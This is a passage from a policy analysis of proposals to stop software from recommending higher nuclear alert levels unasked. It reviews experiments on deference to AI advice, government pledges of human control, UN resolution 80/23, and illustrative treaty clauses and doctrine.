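An officer can reasonably give the advice some weight, since the machine may have detected something the officer missed. But if the officer has already seen all the machine's data, the advice is only a second reading of the same evidence, and treating it as independent confirmation counts that evidence twice.

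### Experiments on following advice

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment included 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

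Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. That average includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so they had no reason to change. They were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer in harder rounds, and 1.7 points more likely when the AI was described as extensively tested.

The estimated switching rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a little more, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

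People switched most often for a human analyst described as extensively tested, though among advisers still in testing they preferred the AI. The case for a ban therefore has to rest on what a machine can do that a colleague cannot, such as repeating its advice every hour or reacting to a rival's machine within seconds, and not on a claim that commanders will obey software when they would have questioned a colleague.

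In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (estimate, easier rounds) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
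| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans | −6.9% | +26.6% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The headline figures, 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for the public, are lower than those in the table because they also count rounds in which the AI was right. The public scored barely better in practice than if they had guessed between two answers, so many of them had good reason to rely on any adviser. But the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

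The high figure for rejecting correct advice deserves more suspicion. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in about 44 percent of rounds, so about 519 easier rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. A cadet who then kept that answer would count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

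The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Relying on testing is a sensible way to decide whom to trust when identifying aircraft. A nuclear warning system would probably also be described as extensively tested, even though nobody can test it against real attacks.

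A study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel provides clearer evidence of resistance. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants made combat decisions with a close replica of a real targeting aid. Across two experiments, the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

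If people grow warier of machines as the stakes rise, they should resist advice about nuclear forces most, though their resistance may depend on what the machine recommends. An officer who rejects a strike recommendation spares the civilians near the target, so caution and distrust of the machine lead to the same choice. But caution could favour following advice to disperse bombers, because an officer who rejects it may lose them.

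Senior officers also attach conditions to their trust in AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, using a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to find out which ones matter. The officers' trust in AI for strategic deliberations depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reported that service members questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a major rival. These are stated attitudes, and people may behave differently when they face a real warning.

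The results weaken the argument that two states' systems could drive each other into a spiral. In the earlier example, where each system slightly overreacts, the crisis grows only if officers on both sides follow more than about 83 percent of the advice. Neither the cadets nor the public changed their answers nearly that often, but they had already committed to an answer, which may have made them less willing to change it.

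Standing orders could still push the share close to 100 percent, because they bind even a sceptical officer, as they did the controller in June 1980. An experiment on individuals would not measure the effect of such orders. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that procedures telling staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants can cause harm even when no individual is biased.

### Whether any study isolates the advice

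The most important measurement for the ban is the difference in how often two groups of commanders raise the alert when both see the same data but only one also sees a recommendation. If there is no difference, removing the recommendation achieves little. The ban would prevent real harm if commanders who see the recommendation raise the alert much more often, especially when no attack is coming.

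Neither the nine-country experiment nor the West Point one shows how many people would have changed their answers without advice, because participants in the control rounds, who received no advice, had no chance to revise. Comparing AI with human advisers shows whether the source matters, and comparing right with wrong advice shows whether people can tell the two apart, but neither comparison shows what happens when there is no advice. Lushenko's surveys measure trust, and the Israeli experiments concern strikes in conventional war, so they cannot supply a figure for nuclear alerts either.

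Participants in the aircraft experiments also judged the picture before they heard the advice. An autonomous escalation recommendation could reach a commander who has not yet formed a view, which might give it more influence. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine made no recommendation. Commanders who get used to unrequested advice could make that error during a real attack.

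Researchers could test this more directly by showing officers a simulated warning and randomly assigning half of them to also see the recommendation "disperse the bombers." Everyone would have the same data, the same time and the same chance to revise. Some scenarios would contain a real attack, because the ban would also do harm if advice helps officers respond to one. If 30 percent of officers dispersed the bombers on the data alone, detecting a rise to 40 percent would take about 350 officers in each group, by the usual statistical standards. That is far fewer people than the Israeli study recruited.

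A third group could see the message "alert criteria met" instead of a recommendation. If its members dispersed the bombers as often as those who saw an explicit recommendation, extending the ban to references to alert criteria would be worth the extra trouble.

### Beliefs that form before any advice

Shanahan thinks the larger danger may come before a machine recommends anything. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (September 2026), he argued that AI's most consequential effects on nuclear operations may come from speeding up decisions and "shaping what commanders believe to be true". He considers automation bias a familiar risk and adds a more insidious one, "epistemic capture". In context, the term suggests a commander whose whole picture of events depends on machines. Such a commander might raise the alert even if no machine recommended it.

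The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that circulated across the American military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to generate the report, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

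The ban would not have covered this case, because a human had asked for the report and the report described a ship without recommending a response. Officers decided how to respond, in a confrontation that involved a nuclear-armed state. The incident is serious evidence for Shanahan's view, but it is a single case and concerned a ship rather than nuclear forces.

Slovic and Lin (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the psychology of leaders. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October, they argue that AI could contribute to nuclear war without recommending a strike. Leaders have limited attention, so an immediate aim such as saving troops can distract them from remote consequences such as famine. They also suffer from psychic numbing, meaning their feelings do not keep pace with the number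 of deaths. AI also strains their attention by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but that a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end sooner and without further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent when it would kill 2 million.

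The researchers then showed both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent, as 100,000 deaths came to look moderate compared with 2 million.

This experiment used no AI, and the participants were not military leaders. It is still relevant to the ban because the set of options changed what people chose, even though every casualty figure was clear and nobody recommended anything. The ban would not address this kind of influence. Slovic and Lin call for institutional guardrails that protect leaders from their own worst impulses.

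### Evidence from conventional targeting

American forces used AI extensively in the war against Iran. Agahi writes that they used it to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Neither account shows how often officers accepted bad recommendations or rejected good ones.

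A strike on a school in Minab on 28 February killed more than 150 people. Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, suggests only that it "may be" an example of harm from AI targeting. Unless investigators establish that AI helped to select the school, the strike is not sound evidence of whether officers defer to machine advice.

The record from Gaza is also disputed. Getto argues that someone who must approve a thousand targets in a day is rubber-stamping them, and considers this documented in Israel's campaign. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to review targets from Israel's Lavender system were probably wrong. In their view, the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders had decided how much error to tolerate before any operator saw a target. A nuclear command could do the same when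 it sets the threshold at which software advises an alert.

### What training and interfaces change

The West Point results suggest that training may help people resist bad advice, but they do not prove it. Cadets also differ from the public in how the academy selects them, what they study and how seriously they may take a military task, any of which could explain why they followed wrong advice less often. Their greater background in AI does not explain the difference, because it did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the other differences. Although the cadets were better at resisting bad advice, they did not make measurably more use of good advice.

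A short course in AI could make people less likely to resist a machine's recommendation. In the nine-country experiment, people with a little background in AI switched more often than people with the least. The experiment compared different people at one moment, so it does not show how taking a course would change someone's behavior. But a military that gave its commanders a short course would still have reason to test them afterwards.

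Explanations worked better in the Israeli military experiments, where explaining the system's recommendations reduced aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. This is a mixed result for the ban, because an officer who distrusts a machine less may also accept more of its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

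Independent verification is also the hardest of these remedies to provide during a nuclear warning, because it requires a separate source of data and time to consult it.

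## What governments have promised so far

In public, governments have mostly promised that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches them on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

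The promises differ in which decisions they cover and how much of the work leading up to those decisions they include. To prevent a machine from recommending a higher alert level without being asked, a promise would have to cover decisions about the readiness of nuclear weapons as well as their use, and advice as well as decisions.

### "Informing and executing"

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises these three states, along with Russia and China, as nuclear powers. They promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet updated in July 2026. In October 2022 the Biden administration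 similarly promised, in its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.

The word "informing" could cover advice, since anyone who gives a president facts, options or recommendations is informing the decision. A recommendation on how to respond to an attack is surely critical to that decision. If software sent one straight to the President, no human would have taken part in that action, and the United States would have broken its promise.

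The promise is much weaker for advice about alerts, because it concerns only decisions to use nuclear weapons, and leaders often raise an alert when no such decision is pending. If a program had suggested the alert of October 1973, it would have informed a decision about readiness, which the promise doesn't mention. The promise could be read to cover such advice because a higher alert affects what a president can later do with the weapons, but that reading would extend it to almost everything a nuclear force does.

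The wording leaves other gaps. A government whose leader has several sources of advice could claim that none of them is "critical". The word "involvement" doesn't specify which human must take part, or when. On the loosest reading, a president who reads a machine's advice would satisfy the promise. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant that, because "informing" would then add nothing to a promise about the decision itself. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" doesn't clarify what involvement is required, because it applies to weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets, and advice to disperse bombers has no target.

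Former officials who worked on the policy seem to read it narrowly. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the issue is "really in the employment decision-making", and that people garble the idea when they turn it into a ban on AI in NC3. He does not expect AI to decide on the first launch, but once nuclear weapons are in use, he expects it to make many decisions, perhaps including further launches. Neither he nor Pranay Vaddi, the other former official in the discussion, addressed unrequested advice about alerts, but their remarks suggest that American officials would not assume the word "informing" already forbids such advice.

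In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines that other governments could endorse. The first draft repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word, but the published version omits it, as Kimball (2026) notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Governments that endorse the declaration therefore promise nothing specific about nuclear decisions. The drafters may have thought that a nuclear clause would mean little to the many states without nuclear weapons whose support they wanted.

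The phrase appeared again in 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action", the outcome document of a summit in South Korea on responsible military AI. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, so at least four nuclear-armed states have accepted the word "informing".

The US commitment has also survived a change of president. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the NPT review conference that it would retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. This leaves out the phrase "all actions critical to" from the earlier wording. Officials can no longer exempt an advisory tool by saying it isn't "critical", but they could argue that one officer somewhere in the process is enough, since the text no longer covers "all actions". The administration may only have wanted a shorter sentence.

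### The Biden–Xi statement

The United States spent about two years seeking a similar promise from China. Thubron's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia* reports that Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged both countries to match the American commitment. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

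Vaddi calls this a much simpler and narrower statement than the American one. He wouldn't call it an agreement, but he considers it a success that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting. McGuire adds that Chinese officials seldom comment on nuclear policy.

The statement covers only the decision whether to use nuclear weapons. It excludes everything before that decision, including detection, assessment, advice and the alert itself. A machine could advise a general to disperse the bombers, or even order the dispersal itself, and humans would still decide whether to use them. The statement therefore covers neither unrequested advice nor a machine that raises readiness without human approval.

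Adding "informing" would have extended the statement to some advice, but only advice about using nuclear weapons. India's position covers more kinds of decision. In February 2026 its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". That includes a decision to join warheads to missiles, even if nobody intends to launch them. But a machine could still recommend doing so, because Misri's sentence applies to decisions and not to the advice behind them.

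### General Assembly resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in NC3, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution is not legally binding. The first two of its four operative paragraphs are the most relevant to machine advice.

In the first, the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. This is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers whole systems instead of one decision. It would cover a program in such a system that advises commanders on alerts. It would also cover an older program that follows written rules, since the demand applies whether or not a system uses AI.

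But the Assembly did not define control or oversight. A government could plausibly say that a system that gives unprompted advice is under human control because a general may refuse the advice, and under human oversight because an officer monitors the software. The demand therefore covers the relevant systems but does not clearly prohibit their use to make recommendations.

States also disagree about what NC3 includes. Su and colleagues write that in China the term mainly means software and applications for command-and-control systems, which is narrower than the American definition. So the same demand might cover an intelligence program in one country and miss a similar one in the other.

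In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI-enabled NC3 systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". If a machine recommends a nuclear strike before any human has considered one, it has arguably initiated a decision, even though a human makes it. On that reading, the wording would cover unrequested advice to launch but not advice to raise an alert, because the decision must concern the use of nuclear weapons. A government could reply, however, that a decision begins only when an official takes it up.

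In the other two paragraphs, which are procedural, the Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures and puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its 2026 session. It comes closer to describing the problem with machine advice in the preamble, where it expresses concern about distorted "decision-making environments", shorter response times, automation bias and misleading outputs. The preamble explains why the Assembly acted but contains no requests to governments.

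The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the text in November by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions.

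Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise the explanations that several of these states gave:

- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3.
- Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
- China gave reasons similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states, although it abstained.
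- Pakistan thought the text overlooked risks outside NC3 and differences in how states run these systems and disclose information about them.

The three Western powers thus voted against a demand that closely resembles their own promise. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that nuclear states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The stated objection is also plausible, but a ban on unrequested advice would largely address it, because militaries could still use AI in early warning. Such a ban would not satisfy a government that doesn't want the United Nations to set rules for its nuclear forces.

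The American delegation was blunter about a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 to 5. The United States had supported an earlier version in 2024, but this time it voted no and warned of a "global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against both resolutions.

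The broader resolution led to informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, which Kimball describes as inconclusive. It is unclear whether the Assembly's 2026 session took the nuclear item further.

### American law and Strategic Command

The official American debate goes back to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the President. In 2021 it recommended that the United States and other key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". This wording would allow any amount of machine advice, because advisers do not authorize anything. The commission also wanted the United States to discuss AI's effect on crisis stability separately with Russia and China.

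In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and a group of House members from both parties proposed making a similar principle law. Their Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred federal spending on autonomous weapons that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, or that select or engage targets for such a launch. The clause on selecting targets covers an earlier step toward launch than the commission's wording does. It might have covered a program that picked targets for a strike, but it would not have covered one that advised dispersing bombers. Congress did not pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025.

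Congress adopted a milder statement in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. It is now American policy that AI should not undermine the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of" a president's decisions on nuclear use. "Execution" refers to what happens after the President has decided, such as sending the order and turning the keys. The section therefore omits the half of the 2022 promise that covered "informing" those decisions. It would not restrict a machine that advised the President to launch or a general to raise an alert.

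Congress can change the policy in each year's authorisation act. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet cites section 1638 and no later act. The stronger American commitment on machine advice is therefore the executive branch's own policy, which a president can change without Congress. Kimball considers policies that can be changed this way inadequate and wants new legislation.

Strategic Command (STRATCOM) has meanwhile described a growing role for AI. In October 2024 its commander spoke of AI as a source of "decision advantage" and a way to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. In 2025 the same commander said STRATCOM would use AI to speed up decisions. The next commander, Richard Correll, went further in March 2026, telling a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse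 and interpret large amounts of data. His statement doesn't establish that AI advises anyone on alerts, since STRATCOM has many other tasks and AI can interpret data without recommending anything.

The command has also promised Congress that a human will be in the loop for informing and executing presidential decisions. That promise is consistent with Correll's testimony as long as people review what the software produces. But the review may become harder to do properly as the amount of data grows, and neither statement specifies how thorough it must be.

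### The other nuclear-armed states

Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that it gives human judgment "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its top political and military leaders. It called this approach an "immutable constant". That field must include alerts, so the scope is very wide. But if humans have the decisive role, machines may have a lesser one, most obviously giving advice. Russia also presented the statement as a description of its existing practice, which outsiders know little about.

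In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI and said that humans bear responsibility for decisions to use force. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" and several similar terms into international agreements, on the grounds that international law does not define them clearly. The objection is partly reasonable, given how much the existing promises leave undefined, but it also gives Russia a convenient reason not to accept a definition.

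China's main unilateral statement is a November 2025 white paper on arms control. It calls for human beings to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to remain under human control. An official can bear ultimate responsibility for ordering an alert that a machine recommended, so the white paper does not rule out such recommendations. A 2021 Chinese position paper had already warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). China therefore recognises the danger of escalation but has not promised to keep AI from recommending it.

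In June 2022, two months before the joint paper, Britain separately pledged to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". Unusually, the second phrase openly allows for such use. "Political control" presumably means control by elected leaders, so the pledge covers little of what software may tell a military commander.

Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that India's Geneva statement and resolution 80/23 both express the view that human judgment must stay at the core of nuclear decisions. India nevertheless abstained on the resolution. Pakistan has told the United Nations that it supports meaningful human control over "nuclear weapons employment decisions" and wants every nuclear-weapon state to endorse the principle. On its own, this wording is no broader than that of the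 Biden–Xi statement, but Pakistan has also endorsed the Blueprint.

The clearest public evidence for Israel and North Korea is their votes against both UN resolutions, but such votes are a poor guide to how a state runs its own forces. Britain and France also voted against resolution 80/23, three years after promising human control.

| Commitment | Decisions covered | Does it cover advice? |
|---|---|---|
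| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Nuclear use | Yes, through "informing" |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Starting or ending nuclear use | Yes, through "informing" |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Nuclear use | No |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out a president's decision on use | No |
| Resolution 80/23, first paragraph | Whatever NC3 systems do | Unclear |
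| Russian report, 2026 | Anything "in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Control of weapons systems | No |
| Indian statement, 2026 | All "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | No |
| Pakistani statement to the UN | Nuclear use | No, though the Blueprint does |

The commitments that clearly cover advice apply only to nuclear use, while the Indian statement covers alerts but not advice about them. Resolution 80/23 and the Russian report might cover both advice and alerts, but only on a generous reading of their vague wording. A state could keep every promise in the table, on a fair reading of each, and still let a machine advise its commanders to raise the alert level.

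In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su and Chernavskikh (2025) find no dedicated framework for governing AI in nuclear forces. They want states to go beyond the idea of a human in the loop and set clear red lines for the extent and type of AI they use.

### Diplomacy in 2026

The five recognised nuclear powers had an opportunity to agree on common wording at the NPT review conference, which ended in May 2026 without a consensus document. It was the third review conference in a row to end that way. According to Perry World House, the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get agreement. Kimball blames the five powers for removing passages that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations. The American, Russian and French reports to the conference are separate national statements that use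 different terms.

Russia objected to resolution 80/23, arguing that the nuclear powers should talk among themselves first. Kimball writes that, as of September 2026, they had held no sustained discussions on how each would put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice.

The United States and China have done slightly more with each other. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two governments could notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. According to Lonergan, China's account of the subsequent meeting between Xi and President Trump included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". In its own account, the United States announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November.

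The statement that "AI must be kept under human control" is broader than the 2024 sentence because it covers all AI, but it is also vaguer. It names no nuclear decision or military function, and a government could argue that nearly any system with an off switch complies. Lonergan points out that the new arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and she regards them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. An incident channel could still help if two states' systems escalate by reacting to each other, because one side could explain why its submarines had sailed, but it would not stop either side's software from recommending a response.

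Shortly before that meeting, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai suggested more specific rules. Both took part in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents their views, one American and one Chinese, on what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security.

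*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes proposals by Sisson and Jiang. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang would prohibit AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents.

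Neither of these red lines covers a machine that advises its own side to raise the alert, because such a machine doesn't attack anyone or decide anything independently. The proposals would, however, remove one possible trigger for bad advice: software that detected an intrusion into its own command network might well recommend higher readiness.

The hotline would help only if someone answered it. Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who doubts the value of the existing military crisis line. Chinese officials refused American calls on it in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Freeman expects that nobody in the Chinese system will want to talk until the top leaders have decided how to respond, which may take days.

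Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly endorsed the proposals. Jiang also urges the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. A shared definition could settle whether humans must also control the advice that machines give. But Russia has already objected to using the term in international agreements.

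## How a ban could be written into agreements, law and doctrine

No existing commitment clearly prohibits a machine from recommending a higher alert level without being asked, so a government that wanted such a ban would need new text. How much of the problem the ban covered would depend on its wording.

### What the drafters must settle

A ban limited to NC3 would leave out much of the software whose advice reaches nuclear commanders. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* describes CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan for linking its conventional command networks. The plan would supposedly give battle commanders AI software that lists possible responses, and one of its main aims is integration with NC3 where appropriate. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, warns that systems next to NC3 can affect escalation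 even if NC3 itself contains no AI. Shanahan adds that no other nuclear state organises its decision-making exactly as the United States does, so the term NC3 would cover different software in each country, as it does in resolution 80/23.

A better test is who receives the advice. The ban would apply to any system that can send a message to someone with the power to raise the readiness of nuclear forces, including a duty officer. That covers a very large number of systems, but most of them never produce output about alerts and would need no changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* gives the example of AI that models how warheads age, which carries much less operational risk than decision support or early warning. A ban based on recipients would not apply to that kind of AI.

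Drafters must also decide whether to include older software that follows written rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024) leaves open whether governance should focus on technologies or on how people use them. Saltini wants a firm line between rule-based programs, which work well when inputs are predictable, and deep learning, which is more capable but harder to understand. That line is useful for judging reliability but not for this ban, since an older program's advice can feed the escalation cycle between two rivals just as a language model's can. Writing "software" instead of "artificial intelligence" in the text would also prevent a military from arguing that a simple program is exempt because it is not AI.

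A ban could define escalation with a list of steps or a general formula. A list of alert levels would be easy to apply, but it would miss unannounced steps, and each country would need its own version. The formula proposed earlier covers any step that changes what a state's own nuclear forces can do or how soon they can do it. Drafters could add examples, such as dispersing bombers, joining warheads to missiles and issuing Russia's preliminary command, and state that the list is incomplete. Retargeting is a borderline step because it changes what a missile would hit but not how soon it could fire. It may be simpler to deal with targeting separately, as the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* does. The bill, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026, would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons.

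The ban should allow advice given on request if it is to be a minimum that reluctant states might accept. The text should add that each request covers only one answer about the current situation, so that a standing instruction does not count as a request.

### Two model clauses

The clauses below are illustrations, and no government has proposed either. In both, "raising the alert status" means taking any step covered by the formula above.

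> *Narrow clause (illustration).* No Party shall use software that recommends raising the alert status of its nuclear forces, unless a person has requested that recommendation, or has judged it before it reaches anyone able to act on it.

> *Broad clause (illustration).* No Party shall use software to produce any output that the software's designers intend, or the Party's personnel use, as unrequested advice to raise the alert status of the Party's nuclear forces.

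The table runs both clauses through the eight cases used earlier to test the definition.

| Case | Narrow clause | Broad clause |
|---|---|---|
| A. A sensor alarm reports a launch | Rightly allows it | Wrongly forbids it if standing orders tie an alert to the alarm |
| B. A red display reads "probability of attack 0.93" | Misses it, even if officers treat red as a signal to act | Catches it if designers or officers treat red as a signal to act |
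| C. A summary says the criteria for a higher alert are met | Misses it | Catches it |
| D. An officer asks for options and gets a ranked list | Rightly allows it | Rightly allows it |
| E. A system advises, unasked, that bombers disperse | Catches it | Catches it |
| F. A conventional-war system gives unrequested advice that would raise nuclear readiness | Catches it | Catches it |
| G. A system advises lowering the alert | Rightly allows it | Rightly allows it |
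| H. A chatbot suggests raising the alert | Catches it if nobody asked for or judged the suggestion | The same, but also wrongly forbids an accurate summary that officers treat as a signal to act |

The narrow clause never forbids too much in these cases, but it misses the two outputs that imply advice without stating it. The broad clause covers both, but the words "or its personnel use" can make it also forbid ordinary warning. Without those words, whether the clause applied would depend on what the designers intended, which is hard to prove.

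The narrow clause is easier to repair with the compromise wording proposed earlier. Drafters could add that an unrequested message counts as a recommendation if it names an alert level above the Party's current one or refers to the Party's criteria for raising its alert. This would cover the summary, but not every red display. The wording must refer to the Party's own level because a report that a rival has gone to full combat readiness also names an alert level, and commanders need to receive such reports.

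Both clauses need the foreseeability limit proposed earlier for the conventional-war system (F) and a sentence protecting descriptive uses of AI. Agahi describes two such uses that a ban should allow: comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and finding unusual sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. The second could prevent a needless alert. Gillibrand's bill offers a drafting model, since it states that its prohibitions do not stop AI from warning of a specific, credible threat to military personnel or installations.

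### A rule about who may propose an alert

A military could approach the problem from the other end and regulate its officers instead of its software. Its doctrine might read:

> *Doctrinal rule (illustration).* Only the commander of nuclear forces, or a named deputy, may propose raising the forces' alert status. The proposal must cite at least two independent sources and give reasons that do not rest on a machine's advice.

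The proposal rule differs from a requirement for human approval. Under an approval rule, a machine may recommend escalation, give reasons and request approval. A general who says yes after three seconds' thought has satisfied the rule. Under the proposal rule, the same message has no effect until an officer is prepared to make the case in their own name. Doing nothing becomes the default again, and an officer who waits does not have to explain why.

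The false alarm of June 1980 shows the difference between the two rules. A human duty controller told bomber crews to start their engines, so an approval rule would have changed nothing. Under the proposal rule, he would have had to call the commander or a deputy, who would have needed a second source. The sensors showed nothing unusual, so the proposal would probably have gone no further.

The rule needs to define "independent." A satellite and a radar are independent sources if the officer can see what each one reports. If a single program merges their data and shows only the result, the officer has one source, no matter how many sensors supplied the data. In a political crisis, the sources might be an intercepted order and a diplomat's report, if neither was based on the other. The rule cannot require evidence that no computer has processed, because hardly any exists. Because it excludes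 the machine's advice but still allows officers to use the machine's descriptions of events, it gives little protection if those descriptions are false.

The rule would also cause delays. Bomber bases that a missile could reach in a few minutes could keep their standing orders if a named officer had proposed those orders in peacetime under the same rule. The President or another national leader could still order an alert without a proposal, since the rule limits only who may propose one.

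An officer could evade the rule by reading a machine's recommendation and then looking for two facts to support it. People who already have a conclusion in mind tend to find such facts. The rule therefore works best with a clause that prevents unrequested recommendations from reaching the officer. The rule would still help on its own, because an officer looking for a second source sometimes finds evidence that there is no attack.

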